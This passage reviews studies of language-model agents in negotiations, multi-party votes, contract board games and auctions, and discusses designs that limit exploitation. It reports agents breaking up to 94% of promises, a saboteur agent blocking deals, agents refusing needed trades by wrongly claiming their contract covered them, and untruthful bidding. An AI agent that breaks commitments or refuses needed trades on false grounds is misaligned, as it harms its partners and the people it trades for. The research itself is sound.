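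In a 2025 competition led by MIT researchers, entrants wrote prompts for agents that then took part in more than 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Warmth describes an agent's manner, so a warm agent can still refuse a bad price.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The final price closely followed the first price either side mentioned and had little to do with how important price was to each side. A partner could exploit this by naming an extreme figure first.

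Telling an agent what its partner wanted didn't help the agent much. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average payoff rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller understood what the buyer wanted but tended to concede it without asking for enough in return.

The researchers tried to correct this with a stricter procedure. Before each offer, an agent had to name something it would give up and something it wanted in exchange. The next table gives the results when both sides knew each other's priorities. The last two columns count a failed negotiation as zero.

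| Procedure | No deal | Buyer's payoff per deal | Seller's payoff per deal | Buyer's payoff per negotiation | Seller's payoff per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free negotiation | 13% | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Every concession needs a demand | 20% | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The seller got slightly more from each deal but made fewer deals and ended up no better off. Together, the two sides lost about 8.5% of their expected gains. With 100 negotiations in each group, the seven extra failures could be due to chance, but the procedure didn't make the deals more efficient.

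Failed negotiations were a much smaller problem in AgenticPay, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 160 simulated tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and flat rentals. The buyers and sellers negotiated the price along with other terms, such as the length of a lease. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, so agents can increase the total gain only by trading the other terms well.

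Between 0.6% and 8.2% of the negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. The deals that agents reached captured, on average, only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible joint gain. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both fair and close to efficient, even though a fully efficient deal could split the gain 72 to 28 and still count as fair. These agents lost far more joint gain by missing good trades than by failing to agree, and making them more forgiving would do little to change that.

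### When one refusal blocks everyone

Firmness did more damage when several parties had to agree. In the negotiations studied by Sarker and colleagues, five parties vote on a package of terms, which passes with four votes. One party secretly wants no agreement and can always vote no, so the other four must all vote yes. Every game contained a package that met the minimum of all four honest parties.

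In the main version, the prompts instructed two of the honest parties to bargain hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached agreement in 47.0% of games and Grok 4.1 Fast agents in 41.5%. The hard bargainers rejected most of the proposals that met their own minimum, 72.3% with Gemini and 80.9% with Grok.

Under such a rule, small changes in the parties' firmness greatly affect how often a package passes. Suppose an honest party proposes a good package, and the other three honest parties must all accept it, each deciding independently. If each accepts with probability 0.5, the package passes one time in eight. If each accepts with probability 0.6, it passes more than one time in five.

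The agents rated one another's trustworthiness after every game, and by the fifth game between 82.5% and 100% of the ratings put the saboteur last. Showing agents their own ratings alone did not significantly raise the number of agreements. Some agents still held out for more from proposers they trusted, and others voted no because they expected the saboteur to block the deal, although its vote wasn't needed.

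Agreement rose when the prompt also explained how to use the ratings in proposals and votes. Grok's agreement rate rose from 41.5% to 53.5% in the main version, and from 45.5% to 68.5% in a version with only one hard bargainer. Gemini's rose by up to 16 percentage points in the second version but did not change significantly in the first. Random ratings with the same instructions brought no significant gain, so the agents needed accurate information as well as advice.

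This is encouraging for designers who want to protect an agent without making it firm with everyone. An agent that deals with the same parties several times can learn to resist the one that obstructs and be more flexible with the rest. However, the saboteur was only trying to prevent a deal. A harder test would be a partner that earns trust by behaving well and then uses it to take more.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

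An enforceable contract can replace some of this trust. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested six models in a board game. Two copies of a model each try to cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each has chips for only one colour. A player can promise to use its chips for its partner's later moves, but it can also break that promise.

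The models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B. The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another model turned the agreed terms into code that made the promised payments automatically. A player that couldn't make a promised payment scored zero for the whole game.

Contracts written in code raised the joint score from 77% of the maximum to 89%. The next table covers the boards where neither player could finish alone.

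| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| In ordinary language, interpreted during the game by another model | 46% |
| In code, carried out automatically | 79% |

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the ones in code, so their terms weren't obviously worse. Both kinds usually left out something the players needed, but players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer extra trades to fill the gaps. In 94% of their refusals, they said the contract already provided for them. An unclear contract can therefore do more harm than no contract, because an agent may wrongly believe it is covered and refuse trades it needs.

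Contracts also changed who gained. On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written in code raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. But when players could instead contract to share points at the end, only one side received any points on 39% of these boards, so enforcement protects an agent against broken promises but not against one-sided terms.

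Agents need to judge terms accurately before they commit to them. In the catering study, 15.1% of the contracts models negotiated left at least one side worse off than it would have been without one. The models also rarely planned for accidents unless the prompt suggested it, although clauses for missed deliveries could have made contracts more valuable at the same level of reliability.

Software can also enforce the rules of a negotiation. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) checked each message against the rules before passing it on. With two models and 30 trials per condition, agents always reached agreement under a structured procedure, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. The checks also made the results less variable.

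Making honesty the best strategy doesn't ensure that a particular model will be honest. The same researchers tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did so in every trial, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were close.

### Agents that trade for people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations in which no real customer could lose money. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which appeared in 2025, is also a simulation, though it is sometimes taken for a market trial. In it, customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The main risk it revealed was that models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A business could exploit this by replying first, without breaking any promise.

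Bergemann and colleagues mention a test closer to real trade, in which sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, tried a bargaining agent called FishBargain. Real trade could change the results in either direction. Sellers with a reputation to protect have more reason to keep their word than the one-off partners in the catering study, but people who can earn money from an agent's weakness have more reason to look for it.

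### Four ways to limit exploitation

The simplest rule is to end the relationship after any breach. The catering benchmark uses this rule, and it performed well against exploiters, apart from the customer's first payments. The harm would appear in longer relationships, where honest suppliers sometimes breach by accident. If an honest supplier has a 5% chance of doing so in each contract, the customer will lose about 40% of its honest suppliers within ten contracts. The 40% figure is calculated rather than measured, because none of the experiments above followed strict agents through a series of contracts.

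A second option is forgiveness that still makes defection unprofitable, as in generous tit for tat. The catering contracts included two such clauses. One let the customer deduct the price of missing goods from its next payment, and the other let the supplier make up a limited shortfall with its next delivery. Adding these clauses didn't make the models break contracts less often. None of these studies had a language model forgive at a set rate or tested whether partners would notice that rate and respond to it.

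A designer can also cap how much an agent can lose to each partner. For example, the agent could play generous tit for tat with q = 0.1 while its partner is less than 50 points ahead in total, and plain tit for tat otherwise. The next table compares the three rules, using the standard payoffs. In the second column, 1% of moves go wrong, and in the others there are no mistakes.

| Rule | Each of two copies, per round | Agent's total after 1,000 rounds against a constant defector | Defector's total |
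|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 999 | 1,004 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2.91 | About 900 | About 1,400 |
| Generous tit for tat with a 50-point cap | 2.82 to 2.91 | 990 | 1,040 |

The cap holds against every partner, because a partner's lead can grow beyond tit for tat's 5 points only when the agent forgives, and the agent stops forgiving once the lead reaches 50. As with a friendly rival, a limited lead means that in an endless game the agent averages at least 1 and its partner at most 3. The agent therefore passes the security, rival and incentive tests and fails only the sucker test, as long as its own moves don't go wrong.

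The cap does little harm when copies play each other because only one of them can be behind at a time. The copy that is ahead keeps forgiving, so their conflicts still end. While the copy that is behind is at its limit, it averages 2.86 points a round and the leader averages 2.82, so the lead gradually shrinks.

The cap is weak against someone who can open new accounts and collect up to 50 points with each one, so the agent needs a reliable way to identify its partners. A 50-point cap gives no protection in a ten-round match, so a designer would have to set it much lower. The agent must also record both sides' moves correctly. Ordinary code could keep the score and decide at random when to forgive, so that the limit wouldn't depend on a language model following its prompt.

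None of the language-model experiments above tested a cap of this kind. The instalments in the catering study come closest, since a customer that pays in stages can stop before it has lost its whole budget. Smaller first payments would further reduce the customer's risk, but the supplier would have to cover more of the starting costs.

Enforceable contracts have the most direct experimental support. In the catering study, the most common kind of cheating was customers withholding the last payment, which a contract could address by having a third party hold the money until the goods arrived. Contracts work less well when the parties can't foresee what might go wrong or can't verify what happened. The board game experiment also used copies of the same model, with no special training in finding loopholes, so it is weak evidence of how contracts would work with a hostile partner.

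These studies used different models, games and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the four options. A proper comparison would test the same models under each rule, both with accidental errors and against partners trained to exploit them. *CoopEval* (2026) is a possible starting point because it compares ways of sustaining cooperation between language-model agents in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma.
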